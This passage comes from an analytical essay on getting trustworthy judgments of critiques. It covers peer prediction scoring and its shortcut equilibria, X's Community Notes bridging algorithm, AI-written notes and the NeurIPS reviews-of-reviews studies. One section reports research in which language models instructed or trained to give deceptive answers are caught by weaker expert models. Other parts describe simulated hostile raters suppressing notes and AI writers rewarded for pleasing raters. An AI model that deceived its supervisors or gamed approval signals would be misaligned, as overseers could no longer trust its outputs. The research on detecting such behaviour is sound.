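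*The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction (2021)* points out that the organiser must also know which pairs of labels are correlated. Shnayder and colleagues show how to estimate these correlations from the reports, but the estimate requires many items, and the number needed grows quickly with the number of possible labels.

### When a shortcut pays better than checking

Suppose both raters, without reading anything, say "warranted" whenever the critique is long, and half of the critiques are long. They always agree when they judge the same dismissal, and they agree half the time when they judge different ones. Their score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, more than three times what they would earn by checking.

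Length is a realistic shortcut, since evaluators in a randomised trial at NeurIPS gave higher scores to reviews that contained useless padding. Raters don't need to conspire to use it, because two copies of the same language model may both score long critiques higher.

Once the other rater uses the shortcut, a careful rater has no reason to keep checking. If length is unrelated to whether the dismissal is warranted, a rater who checks and a rater who goes by length will agree only by chance, so both earn 0. Careful checking and the shortcut are therefore both equilibria, but the shortcut pays more and takes less work.

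Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, proved that this problem affects every scoring rule that uses only raters' reports and works without knowing how honest reports are distributed. For each such rule, there are situations in which every rater would earn more, after accounting for effort, by reporting something irrelevant that takes little effort.

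Gao and colleagues prove this by supposing that an easy signal, such as length, has the same statistical pattern across raters as careful judgments. A rule based only on the reports can't distinguish the two, so it must pay the same for both. Since careful judgments take effort and the easy signal doesn't, every rater prefers the easy signal. This shows that no such rule is safe in all situations, but not that raters will always find a shortcut. In the experiments that Gao and colleagues cite, some groups reported truthfully, while another settled on uninformative answers.

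### Checking a few labels against the truth

Gao and colleagues propose having trusted evaluators check a random sample of labels. Raters earn more on the sampled items if they agree with the trusted evaluator, and receive a fixed payment on all the others. Their pay doesn't depend on what other raters do, so they gain nothing by taking the same shortcut.

Although peer prediction makes the unchecked labels count too, Gao and colleagues proved that it increases the number of checks needed. Their proof covers every suitable rule they knew of, under fairly mild conditions. When other raters are using a shortcut, peer prediction pays a rater for using it too, and the checks must outweigh that payment.

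The difference can be large. Suppose checking a dismissal takes effort worth 0.02 points to the same raters, who are right 80% of the time. On the sampled items, they earn a point for agreeing with an evaluator who is always right, minus their expected agreement with that evaluator on different items. Careful raters then average 0.252 on these items, and raters who use length average 0.

| Payment for labels outside the sample | Share of labels that the evaluator must check |
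|---|---|
| A fixed amount | 8% |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh's peer prediction score | 61% |

With a fixed payment, honesty is the best choice at 8% whatever the other raters do, while peer prediction needs 61% just to make honest work pay as well as the shared shortcut. These shares depend on the invented costs and on using the same scale for both payments, but they show how peer prediction can make the problem worse. James Wright and colleagues used trusted checks with fixed payments to run peer grading in a large university class for three years, and reported that it worked well.

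Dasgupta and Ghosh rejected random checks as too wasteful when there are many items. They may be right that an employer can't afford enough of them. But if raters share a good shortcut, peer prediction doesn't help that employer, because combining it with random checks would require even more checks than using checks alone. Checks also require someone whose second-order labels can be trusted, and such a person may be hard to find for the most difficult claims.

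### Can the rules remove shortcuts?

Shnayder and colleagues reply that raters have no reason to use a shortcut if honest work earns more. This happens when careful judgments agree strongly and vary enough from item to item. But in the example with long critiques, if both raters can tell exactly which critiques are long, the shortcut earns more than honest work unless fewer than about 8% or more than about 92% are. Less obvious shortcuts earn less because raters apply them inconsistently.

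Another reply is that an organiser could stop rewarding the shortcut by measuring length and comparing long critiques only with long ones and short critiques only with short ones. Raters who relied on length would then always agree, whether they judged the same dismissal or different ones, so they would score 0. Careful raters would still score 0.151, provided length is unrelated to whether a dismissal is warranted.

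Yuqing Kong and Grant Schoenebeck proposed a general version in 2018. Raters report both their careful judgment and the shortcut, and the rule pays only for what the judgment adds. This answers Gao and colleagues well when the organiser can name the shortcut. It doesn't help with a shortcut nobody has thought of, such as a confident tone that makes bad objections sound convincing.

### Scoring written reviews

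Second-order raters often explain their judgments, but most peer prediction rules can't score an explanation. Lu and colleagues found a way to score written reviews with a language model. The model can estimate how likely one text is given another, so it can measure how much one review helps predict a second review of the same paper.

Their first method simply rewards a review for making another review of the paper more predictable. Reviewers could do well under that method by repeating the paper's abstract, since other reviews will mention the same subject. A second method therefore gives the model the abstract first. In simplified form, its score is:

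score = ln P(other review | this review and the abstract) − ln P(other review | the abstract)

A review that only paraphrases the abstract scores about 0. Lu and colleagues also had a language model summarise and rephrase the reviews before scoring them, so that two reviewers wouldn't earn points for writing in the same style.

They tested the methods on ICLR paper reviews and Yelp customer reviews. Removing information from reviews in various ways lowered the average score under the first method. Replacing human ICLR reviews with ones by GPT-4 lowered scores under both methods, and reviews by the weaker GPT-3.5 scored lower still. The drop was larger when the score took the abstract into account. Those models are now old, so the ranking is little evidence about current AI reviewers, but it does show that the scores can separate specific reviews from generic ones on average. Nobody tested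 whether the objections in high-scoring reviews were correct.

A deeper problem is that such scores may give little credit to a warranted dismissal if only one reviewer knows the grounds for it. In one review that Lu and colleagues quote, the reviewer leaned towards rejecting a paper because people already knew how to learn the functions it discussed, and cited a textbook exercise. If no other reviewer knew that exercise, the objection would be little help in predicting their reviews. Since most issues in peer review are raised by only one reviewer, peer prediction could discourage many valuable objections.

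The problem is less severe if all the raters assess the same written objection. This makes peer prediction better suited to judging a critic's objections than to rewarding critics for finding new ones. Lu and colleagues' method could also score written critiques of critiques, though their experiments did not include any.

### Scoring AI models with a weaker model

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. Several models, the participants, answer a question. Another model, called the expert although it may be much weaker, estimates how likely one participant's answer is before and after reading another's. The participant whose answer the expert reads, the source, receives:

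score = ln P(target's answer | source's answer) − ln P(target's answer)

Suppose the expert first gives the target's answer a probability of 0.2. If seeing the source's answer raises this to 0.4, the source scores ln 2, or about 0.69. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, the source scores −0.69. The method repeats this for every pair of participants and every expert, then adds up each participant's scores. The answers include the models' reasoning, so the score depends on much more than the final answer.

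The first of Qiu and colleagues' two theoretical results is that honest answers form an equilibrium that rewards participants at least as well as any other, if all participants and experts start with the same beliefs about how the participants' answers are related. They call this assumption unrealistic because models learn from different data and people have different experiences.

The second result allows beliefs to differ, as long as the differences are limited and everyone's beliefs come from the same overall distribution. With enough participants and experts, honesty is then approximately an equilibrium for a slightly modified scoring rule. Nobody can gain more than a small amount, ε, by lying. The result holds with probability 1 − δ when the numbers of participants and experts are each at least:

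(16(I₀ + L₀) / ε) × ln((I₀ + L₀) / ε + |A| / δ)

I₀ limits how strongly one answer can predict another, L₀ limits how much beliefs can differ, and |A| is the number of possible answers. With two possible answers, I₀ + L₀ = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 630 participants and 630 experts. Smaller groups might be enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The training experiment had four participants and one expert.

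In that experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. To repair it, they had four copies of the original model answer questions, with one copy instructed to deceive, and had an expert model with only 0.135 billion parameters score the answers. Training on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers recovered most of the lost accuracy. Asking a model to judge the answers directly worked less well, even when that model had 7 billion parameters.

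Peer prediction also became better at separating honest answers from deceptive ones as the participants became stronger relative to the expert. Direct judges did worse than guessing when deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the gap was more than a hundredfold. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a strong expert can work out the target's answer without help, but a weak expert relies more on the source's answer, so an honest one helps it more and a misleading one does more harm.

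This is the most promising result for supervising critics who know more than their supervisors. It also held when the participants came from different model families, and when one of them had learned through ordinary training on human feedback to mislead people.

But a method that detects deception may not detect mistakes. When Qiu and colleagues compared scores with the correctness of individual answers, the correlation was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, about 0 with a 3-billion one and −0.16 with a 7-billion one. A 7-billion-parameter direct judge reached 0.24. Correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low, but this doesn't explain the negative one. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several experts on a small set of questions with known answers and choosing the best, so their method still needs some gold labels.

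Results also varied by subject. The correlation between average scores and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The method may therefore be weakest on claims that a proof or test can't settle, where the lack of gold labels is most serious.

The method can also fail when many participants are deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, it rewarded deception when at least two of the four participants were deceptive. It still favoured honesty with a much smaller expert when two were deceptive, but the results were mixed when three were.

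### From answers to dismissals

Qiu and colleagues scored answers to questions, which are claims, and did not test judgments of critics. To apply their method to dismissals, one could show each participant a claim and a critique and ask them to explain in writing whether the dismissal is warranted. The expert would then measure how well each assessment predicts the others.

The expert would have to read the claim and the critique before making its first estimate. If its estimate accounted for raters' tendency to approve long critiques, it would already predict "warranted" for a long one, and a rater who relied on length would earn nothing. This is the same remedy as giving Lu and colleagues' model the abstract first. A weak expert might miss subtler shortcuts, though, so the weakness that helps it detect deception could also make it easier to fool with them.

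It is harder to keep raters independent when they judge dismissals than when they answer questions. Participants who answer a question separately may make different mistakes, but second-order raters all read the same critique. A persuasive false objection can mislead them all in the same direction, and their assessments will then predict each other very well. Using different models as raters would help only if the same critiques didn't fool them all.

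A fair test of this payment scheme would need a set of dismissals with gold labels that the scoring rule does not use, including dismissals of false objections that most raters believe. If raters who reject these objections score lower than those who accept them, training on the scores would make second-order labels worse.

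## The case for trusting ratings that opposed camps share

Raters who share a bias will agree whether or not they are right. Bridging is meant to solve this by counting a rating as strong evidence only when people who usually disagree both give it. Meta's *Community Notes*, a guide for users of Facebook, Instagram and Threads, gives the example of three people who rate notes about football. Alex and Harshita find the same five notes helpful, and Maria finds all five unhelpful. Later, all three rate a new note as helpful. Alex and Harshita would probably have agreed anyway, so Maria's rating is the better evidence that the note is good.

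Community Notes, on the social media platform X (formerly Twitter), was the first system to do this on a large scale. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. The post is the claim, the note is the criticism, and each rating is a second-order label. By October 2026, volunteers had written 3.1 million notes and given them 235 million ratings, as Wack and Warren (2026) report in *Fact-check?*. X displays a note under a post if "enough contributors from different points of view rate that note as helpful".

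### What the raters judge

Many notes dispute only part of a post. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) describes one that responded to a post by Congresswoman Lauren Boebert with a link to the official record of a vote. The note acknowledged that she "may have worked with local stakeholders", so it was clear which part of her post it disputed.

Other notes address a claim that the post only implies. The former footballer Joey Barton asked a sarcastic question that hinted at a link between COVID-19 vaccines and rising cancer rates, without mentioning vaccines. The note on his post addressed that link. A rater who takes Barton's question literally might think the note rebutted a claim he never made, while one who goes by its obvious meaning would not.

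Raters of Community Notes on X choose "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful" and can give reasons. *COMMUNITYNOTES* (2025), a dataset for studying these notes, lists the reasons for "not helpful": the note is incorrect, omits key points, cites unreliable sources or isn't needed. A rater who ticks "incorrect" thinks the note's objection is wrong, while one who ticks "not needed" may think it is right but unimportant. The core of X's algorithm uses only the overall rating, so it can give a false note and a trivial one the same score.

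Some notes argue that a post is not misleading and needs no note. If someone has already proposed a critical note, the defending note answers the critic directly. Wack and Warren found that 19.6% of all notes defend the post, but X shows these notes only to raters, as extra information.

In March 2022, X stopped giving any status to notes that defend a post, explaining that raters often thought the posts didn't need a note. It later began giving these notes statuses again, but not the "helpful" status that a note needs to be displayed. X says it plans to change this. The 2022 ratings make the original explanation look weak. In 11% of the unhelpful ratings given to notes that defended a post, the rater said the post didn't need a note. For notes that criticised a post, the figure was 49%.

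Because of this rule, readers never learn that raters have rejected a dismissal. They see a post without a note, just as they would if nobody had checked it. Wack and Warren studied 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok, X's AI assistant, to verify. Only 3.3% of them had a displayed note, and 84% had no note at all.

### How the algorithm looks for agreement

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the algorithm while they were working at Twitter. It predicts each rating with this formula:

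r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

Here r is the rating that user u gives note n, with 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The other terms are:

- μ, how readily raters in general call notes helpful
- i_u, how much more or less generous this rater is than others
- i_n, how helpful the note is after allowing for raters' generosity and viewpoints
- f_u, the rater's viewpoint, as a position on a single scale
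- f_n, the note's viewpoint, on the same scale

The model estimates all five values, including which side each rater is on, from the pattern of ratings alone, as in the example of Alex, Harshita and Maria. The product f_u·f_n is positive and raises the predicted rating when a rater and a note are on the same side of the scale, and is negative and lowers it when they are on opposite sides.

To find the values, the algorithm minimises the following sum over all the ratings:

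(actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (μ² + i_u² + i_n²) + 0.03 × (f_u² + f_n²)

The second and third parts are penalties that keep the values close to 0 unless the ratings strongly support larger positive or negative values. The penalty on i_n is five times the penalty on f_n, so the model tends to attribute a note's support to a shared viewpoint when one could explain it. To qualify for display, a note needs an i_n of at least 0.40 and an f_n between −0.5 and 0.5, and must meet other conditions, such as a minimum number of ratings.

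The examples in the table are invented. The two camps are equal in size, with f_u at 0.5 in one and −0.5 in the other, and μ + i_u is 0.2 for every rater. Each note has a very large number of ratings.

| "Helpful" ratings in camp A | In camp B | i_n | f_n | Qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 0.50 | 0 | yes |
| 100% | 40% | 0.50 | 0.60 | no |
| 100% | no ratings | 0.36 | 0.89 | no |

The first two notes have the same overall support, so a simple vote would treat them alike. The third has unanimous support, but only from camp A. Its ratings fit a good note and a partisan one equally well, and because the penalties are unequal, the model attributes more than half of the support to viewpoint.

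The algorithm also filters raters. After a first round of scoring, it checks how often each rater's early ratings matched the notes' outcomes, then scores the notes again without the raters who did badly. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores* gives the formula:

rater's score = (s − 10h) / t

In this formula, t is the number of a rater's early ratings on notes that ended up rated "helpful" or "not helpful", and s is the number that matched the outcome. The penalty h is the number of times the rater approved a note that others clearly identified as abusive. A rater's ratings count only if their score is at least 0.66. A rater who matched 14 of 20 outcomes scores 0.70 and passes. With one approval of an abusive note, the same rater would score 0.20 and fail.

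The score uses only ratings made within 48 hours of the note's creation and before the note had a status, so that raters can't copy the result. But it has no gold labels, so it compares raters with other raters, as peer prediction does. Someone who keeps spotting errors that both camps miss will therefore look unreliable.

### Why so few notes pass

X displays only about 9% of the notes that people propose. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, shows that the core algorithm rejects many notes because they have too few ratings, even when those ratings are good. The penalty on i_n has the same effect as giving every note about nine extra ratings of zero:

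i_n = r̄ × k / (k + 9)

Here k is the number of real ratings, and r̄, the mean residual, is the average amount by which those ratings exceed the model's prediction, which is based on the raters' generosity and viewpoints. Since i_n must reach 0.40, a note with a mean residual of 0.5 needs 36 ratings, and one with 0.6 needs 18.

| Mean residual | Ratings needed |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 9 |
| 0.60 | 18 |
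| 0.50 | 36 |
| 0.45 | 72 |
| 0.42 | 180 |

Without the penalty, a handful of friends could get a note displayed. But the penalty also means that a slightly less popular note can need many times as many ratings, and may never get them.

Laprevotte found 529,847 undisplayed notes that met all the main conditions except the one on i_n. About a third of them would eventually qualify if they kept getting ratings like the ones they already had. Among those at least 180 days old, 44% had received no ratings from established raters after the first day, and 69% had received none after the third.

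A favourable rating can even lower a note's i_n. Suppose a note has 36 ratings and a mean residual of 0.5, which gives it an i_n of 0.400, just enough to qualify. A generous rater, whose expected rating is 0.7, then calls it helpful. This adds a residual of only 0.3, so i_n falls to 0.398 and the note no longer qualifies.

Delays matter too, because most people see a post soon after it appears, and displayed notes arrive an average of 26 hours after the post. In late 2025, X added another scoring model that allows notes to appear with fewer ratings, so the table describes the core algorithm but not every way a note can be displayed.

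### Simulating biased and hostile raters

Nobody knows the true helpfulness of a real note, so it is hard to measure how many good notes the algorithm rejects. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, therefore simulated both notes and raters. They gave each note a true helpfulness and viewpoint, and each rater a true generosity and viewpoint. They generated ratings from these values, with some randomness, and ran X's published code on the ratings. A note counted as truly helpful if its true values met the thresholds for display.

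When 2,000 raters each rated all of 2,000 notes, the algorithm left only 1.3% of the helpful ones unpublished. Real raters see only a tiny share of notes, so the main simulations spread 1.84 million ratings over 20,000 notes as unevenly as on X. The algorithm then suppressed more than 40% of helpful notes in most settings, and 30–40% in the mildest one, which had no polarised camps. When raters differed widely in generosity, it suppressed more than 80%.

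The algorithm also published notes that fell short of the true thresholds, and these made up almost 80% of published notes when the notes themselves were highly polarised. Both kinds of error became less common when raters mostly rated notes from the other camp, which supports the basic idea of bridging. In calm settings, many of the mistakes were small, and the published notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than those that deserved publication.

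Truong and colleagues then added raters who consistently marked down helpful notes but otherwise behaved honestly. When these made up about 12% of all raters, the system published only unhelpful notes.

A rough calculation shows how a small minority of raters could keep a good note from reaching 0.40. If the note has a mean residual of 0.5 and 12% of its raters switch from "helpful" to "not helpful", the mean falls to about 0.38 and stays below 0.40 however many ratings the note gets.

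The rater filter, which should prevent this, removed most of the bad raters only while they were rare, because it compares raters with outcomes that their own ratings helped to produce. Once there were enough bad raters to change those outcomes, the filter was comparing raters with the wrong consensus and stopped removing the bad ones. Truong and colleagues also simulated bad raters who targeted only notes with one viewpoint. At about 20% of all raters, they suppressed every helpful note on that side and left the other side almost untouched. When raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one camp, a much smaller group was sometimes enough, in one case about 5%.

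These simulations don't show that anyone has done this on X. In the data that Truong and colleagues used, 12% of raters would be about 138,000 people. An attack on selected notes would need far fewer. Laprevotte took real notes that the core algorithm had published and simulated adding hostile ratings from established accounts. One account could suppress 24% of the notes, and five could suppress 66%.

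The simulations by Truong and colleagues also define a good note as one that is helpful and not too partisan. Under that definition, suppressing an accurate note that only one camp likes would count as correct, so the results show how well the algorithm measures agreement across camps but not whether that agreement indicates accuracy.

### Publishing by precedent

Laprevotte proposes that X should publish a note if it has already published others on weaker evidence. This rule doesn't penalise notes for having few ratings. It keeps the core algorithm's estimates of raters' generosity and viewpoints but ignores its estimates for the note itself.

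For each camp, the rule measures four things: how strongly its members support the note, how strongly they oppose it, how many have rated it, and how many of those hold views far from the centre. That gives eight measures in total. One note has stronger evidence than another if it does at least as well on all eight, with more counting as better for everything except opposition. The rule publishes a note if:

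1. It has stronger evidence than at least five notes that X published in the past.
2. No note that X rated "not helpful" has stronger evidence than it does.
3. It has a minimum amount of support, equal to about eight typical ratings.
4. It would still pass if either camp added one more rating with the greatest possible opposition.

The rule compares the strength of support for past notes, regardless of their content, so it repeats X's earlier judgments about how much agreement is enough, including any bad ones.

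To test the rule, Laprevotte replayed the ratings of 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026 in the order they arrived. X had published 91,670 of the notes. The rule would have published 105,019, including 35,945 that X had not. Among the notes published by both, the rule was faster for 69%, and its median lead across all the shared notes was 0.9 hours.

X occasionally asks randomly chosen users to rate a note. These raters haven't sought out the post, so they are less likely to have strong feelings about it. Laprevotte excluded their ratings from the rule and used them to grade the results.

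| Notes | Number | Share of random raters' verdicts that were "helpful" |
|---|---|---|
| Published by both | 69,074 | 92.0% |
| Published only by X | 22,596 | 86.5% |
| Published only by the rule | 35,945 | 85.8% |

The random raters liked the added notes about as much as the notes that only X had published, but less than all the notes X published, which scored 90.8%. Part of the gap arises because the rule publishes some notes early. X fixes a note's status two weeks after someone writes it. The rule added 35,945 notes, and about a third of those it published before the two-week point would have failed on the evidence available at that point. If the rule waited two weeks, it would add only 22,351 notes, but these scored 91.0%.

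Lowering the threshold for i_n worked less well than the precedent rule. At 0.31, the core algorithm added about as many notes as the rule did, but where the two methods disagreed, the random raters preferred the rule's choices by 3.4 percentage points. A looser version of X's newer scoring model did slightly better than the rule in a similar comparison, so precedent may not be the best way to publish more notes.

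Because the rule publishes notes on less evidence, it also makes it harder for hostile raters to suppress good notes and easier for organised supporters to promote bad ones. When Laprevotte added the rule to the core algorithm, the share of published notes that a single hostile account could suppress fell from 24% to 6%, but the share of pending notes that five friendly accounts could get published rose from 4% to 18%.

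The random raters are independent of the people who chose to rate the notes, so they are a useful check. However, they still judge helpfulness, and nobody checked whether the 35,945 added notes were accurate.

### AI writes, people rate

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI programs that write notes. Human raters still decide which notes X displays, and the same algorithm applies to notes written by humans and by AI. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who help run the system, describe it in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*.

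A new AI writer must first produce 50 test notes. At least 95% of them must have working links, and automatic checks look for abuse, opinion and failure to address the post's claims. After that, the number of notes it may submit depends on its recent record:

hit rate = (helpful notes − unhelpful notes) / all notes

A writer's hit rate is the percentage of their notes that raters approve minus the percentage they reject, leaving out undecided notes with fewer than 10 ratings. A writer with a hit rate of 10% can submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% can submit 500, the maximum. Human writers would have a hit rate of only 1.4% under this system, because raters approve 10.4% of their notes and reject 9.0%.

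In June 2026, X's own program, the Community Writer, wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that raters found helpful, while using only 22% of the ratings. When it and another writer both proposed notes on a post, its note came first 60% of the time. Between September 2025 and September 2026, the number of helpful notes per day from all writers rose by 86%.

The program first uses a model to predict which posts are likely to get a helpful note. Two versions of Grok then search the web and write drafts, and other models filter the drafts. One filter predicts whether raters will like a draft, and another compares it with recent notes that raters accepted or rejected. For posts with images or video, a third filter checks whether the cited web pages support the note.

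After submission, another model tracks the ratings and deletes notes that seem unlikely to succeed. It can do this after only three ratings if its confidence is high enough. People still decide what X displays, but the model can delete a note before most raters have seen it, which gives the first few raters a lot of influence.

All this filtering is needed because human attention is scarce. A note effectively needs 10 ratings to be displayed, and 54% of undecided notes have fewer. An AI writer can produce notes far faster than volunteers can rate them, so each bad note takes ratings that a good one could have received.

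The design also rewards the program for pleasing raters. A false note that both camps like raises the program's hit rate as much as a true one, and later versions can learn from that success. The check on sources offers some protection, but Miller, Baxter and colleagues measured success by raters' verdicts and didn't separately test whether the notes were true.

Human writers remain important, since 30% of posts with a helpful note had no AI note. Another 42% had only AI notes. Miller, Baxter and colleagues take this 42% to mean that people saw no need for an alternative, but human writers may not have seen some of those posts.

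### Agreement and accuracy

Agreement across camps is evidence of accuracy if the camps make different mistakes. A partisan falsehood will usually put off one side, while a link to an official record may persuade both. But bridging would approve a false note if both camps shared the mistaken belief behind it, and would block a true note if one camp rejected it because it was inconvenient.

The notes that X displays seem fairly accurate on at least one divisive topic. Miller, Baxter and colleagues report that Matthew Allen and colleagues (2024) examined notes about COVID-19 vaccines and found 97% of them entirely accurate. This is encouraging, although notes on vaccine claims can often cite a large body of published research.

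Among posts in Wack and Warren's data with a Grok verdict and at least one critical note, Grok had judged about 71% to be false. Among those whose critical notes X later displayed, the figure was about 81%. Raters therefore favoured notes on posts Grok had judged false, but Grok had judged about a fifth of the posts with displayed notes to be true.

Grok is a very imperfect standard of accuracy. Wack and Warren cite a test in which it agreed with individual professional fact-checkers 58% of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other. If its errors are unrelated to the ratings, they make the raters look less accurate than they are. Some notes on true posts were also reasonable additions, since 37% of them addressed context, framing or details rather than the main claim. Such a note can be accurate and useful even if it gives readers no good reason to reject the post.

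Wojcik and colleagues tested the bridging algorithm by surveying Twitter users who weren't part of the programme. Those who saw notes chosen by bridging were 41% less likely to agree with the post's main claim than those who saw no note. Notes chosen by a large majority vote reduced agreement by 22%. In a later survey with different posts, notes chosen by bridging reduced it by 26%.

Wojcik and colleagues call these notes "objectively informative", but the surveys measured whether the notes changed people's minds, which a persuasive false note on a true post could also have done. The surveys are better evidence that bridging finds notes with wide appeal. Compared with majority voting, bridging raised the notes' perceived helpfulness by about 10 percentage points among Republicans and about 3 among Democrats. The parties still differed in the later survey, where nearly 80% of Democrats and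 just under half of Republicans found the chosen notes helpful.

The absence of a note is much weaker evidence than the presence of one. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH, 2024) argues that people rarely reach consensus on polarising issues, so the system fails where it matters most. Truong and colleagues report that, in the CCDH's study of election disinformation, users never saw the accurate notes that volunteers had written for 74% of the misleading posts.

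Posts about politics and government in Wack and Warren's sample fit this argument. About 20% had at least one note, a higher share than for most topics, but only 2.7% had a note that was displayed. So about one in seven political posts with notes had one displayed, compared with one in three for technology and one in five overall. Polarisation may not be the only reason, because some notes defended the post and could never be displayed.

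Consensus can also come too late even when the facts are easy to check. *The trust consensus paradox*, from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, examined widely shared false claims about two hurricanes that hit the United States in 2024. Only 10% of the claims in its sample received a visible note, after an average delay of 46 hours.

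## The case that reviews of reviews repeat the faults of reviews

All the proposals so far try to get good second-order labels from imperfect raters. Sceptics doubt that this can work, because people who judge critiques have the same limited time, uneven knowledge and personal tastes as the people who write them. If reviewers are biased and inconsistent about papers, there is no obvious reason to expect them to do better with each other's reviews. Most of the evidence comes from science, where journals and conferences have long rated their reviewers.

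### What a meta-reviewer decides

At a large conference, several reviewers each criticise a paper, score it and state their confidence, and the authors can usually reply. A meta-reviewer, often called an area chair, then weighs the reviews and replies and writes a meta-review, a summary with a recommendation. If a reviewer says that a key experiment is missing and the authors say it is in the appendix, the meta-reviewer can open the appendix, question the reviewer, ask someone else, or simply side with the majority.

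*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) points out that no fixed rule specifies how reviewers should turn their opinions on soundness or novelty into a score, or how chairs should turn scores and critiques into a decision. A meta-reviewer judges dismissals only as a step towards a verdict on the paper, and can leave a disputed objection unresolved if another is enough for rejection.

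Scoring a review's quality is different from judging whether its dismissal is warranted. A thorough, polite and well-argued review can be wrong about the one fault it treats as fatal, while a two-line review that is almost useless to the authors can identify a real error in the main theorem. Only the second dismissal is warranted, but the first review would probably get the higher quality score.

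Editors often settle disagreements by asking another reviewer. In the journal simulations in *Can editors save peer review from peer reviewers?* (D'Andrea and O'Dwyer, 2017), asking another reviewer reduced the harm done by bad reviewers but did not eliminate it. Indifferent reviewers who accepted weak papers did the most harm, more than selfish reviewers who rejected good ones.

### Rating reviews at NeurIPS

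*Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023) provides the main evidence for the sceptical view. In the study, 7,740 volunteers from the NeurIPS 2022 conference completed 24,638 evaluations of 9,870 reviews. The volunteers were 3,429 authors, who rated reviews of their own papers; 2,395 reviewers, who rated other people's reviews of a paper they had also reviewed; 493 meta-reviewers responsible for the papers; and 1,423 outsiders who had worked on other papers at the conference.

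Each evaluator had access to the paper and scored the review's overall quality from 1 to 7. They also rated, on a five-point scale, whether the reviewer understood the paper, covered everything required, supported the criticisms and gave constructive feedback.

Goldberg and colleagues ran a separate randomised trial to test whether evaluators favour long reviews. They took one review of each of ten papers and wrote a longer version of each review without adding new information. For example, they repeated the summary in other sections, copied in the paper's abstract and wrote out the answers to the form's multiple-choice questions. The average length rose from 268 to 755 words. Each of 458 outsiders rated either the original or the padded version of one review.

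The padded reviews averaged 4.29 and the originals 3.73. Evaluators who had served as reviewers scored the padded versions 0.58 points higher, and those who had served as meta-reviewers scored them 0.39 points higher, so seniority did not remove the bias. Scores rose on all four criteria, most on coverage (0.83 points), even though the padded reviews covered nothing new.

Authors had a different bias, against reviews that recommended rejecting their papers. Goldberg and colleagues found 418 pairs of evaluations in which the same author had rated two reviews of the same paper, one recommending acceptance and the other rejection. The two reviews were similar in length, and their average scores from other evaluators were within a point of each other. Authors scored the rejecting review 1.4 points lower on average. Authors know their papers best, so some of this gap may come from false objections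 that other evaluators missed. But none of the other groups showed a strong preference for favourable reviews, which suggests that most of the gap comes from resentment.

To measure disagreement, Goldberg and colleagues took pairs of evaluators who had rated the same two reviews and checked whether they ranked the reviews in the same order. Leaving out ties, evaluators disagreed 28–32% of the time, depending on whether the comparison used the overall score or one of the criteria. Random scores would produce disagreement half the time. By the same measure, reviewers at NeurIPS 2016 disagreed about papers 25–30% of the time.

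Evaluators can disagree 30% of the time and still be fairly accurate. Suppose one review in each pair really is better, and each evaluator independently identifies it with probability a. Two evaluators then disagree with probability 2a(1 − a), so a 30% disagreement rate means that each is right about 82% of the time, close to the 85% assumed in the earlier example of 1,000 claims. But the padding trial shows that evaluators do not err independently, so a shared preference for long reviews may make them look more accurate than they are.

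Goldberg and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in scores reflects the reviews themselves. They treated each score as the sum of three parts:

score = quality of the review + generosity of the evaluator + everything else

The table compares their results with an earlier analysis of paper scores at NeurIPS 2014 that used the same model. The first two rows give the variance of each part as a multiple of the variance in quality, and the last row is derived from them.

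| | Reviewers rating reviews | Authors rating reviews | Reviewers rating papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's generosity | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| Everything else | 1.47 | 1.47 | 1.01 |
| Share of variation due to quality | 34% | 31% | 45% |

By this measure, scores of reviews are noisier than scores of papers. An organiser would have to average the scores of about eight reviewers for each review before quality accounted for 80% of the variation, compared with about five for each paper. Few conferences could find eight people to judge every review. Averaging would not remove the length bias, because "quality" in this model means whatever evaluators have in common, including a shared taste for long reviews.

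Evaluators also disagreed about how much each criterion matters. Goldberg and colleagues looked for the single rule that best predicted the overall score from the four criterion scores. Its predictions were off by 0.45 points on average, compared with 0.40 points (adjusted to the same scale) for a similar rule for papers.

The volunteers knew they were in a study, and their ratings had no consequences. If rewards for reviewers depended on the ratings, evaluators might take more care, but they might also trade favours.

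A more important limitation is that the study did not test whether the reviewers' objections were correct. The closest criterion was whether the reviewer's evaluations were "well supported". The results are strong evidence against using overall quality scores as second-order labels, but raters may do better with a narrower question.

### Evidence that review quality can be measured

Medical journals provide the best evidence against the sceptics. Over three and a half years, editors at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* scored 4,161 reviews by 395 reviewers on a scale of 1 to 5. Callaham and colleagues (1998) compared these scores with the number of known flaws that 124 of the reviewers reported in a fictitious manuscript. Highly rated reviewers reported twice as many flaws as poorly rated ones, and the correlation between reviewers' average ratings and the number of flaws they reported was 0.53.

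The flaw count is a gold label that does not depend on anyone's opinion of the review, so the editors' ratings must have captured something real. But a correlation of 0.53 means the ratings account for only about 28% of the variation in flaws reported. Each reviewer's rating was an average over about ten reviews, so a single rating would predict much less. The count of known flaws is also not reduced when a reviewer raises false objections. People who write long reviews may find more flaws, raise more false objections and impress editors more.

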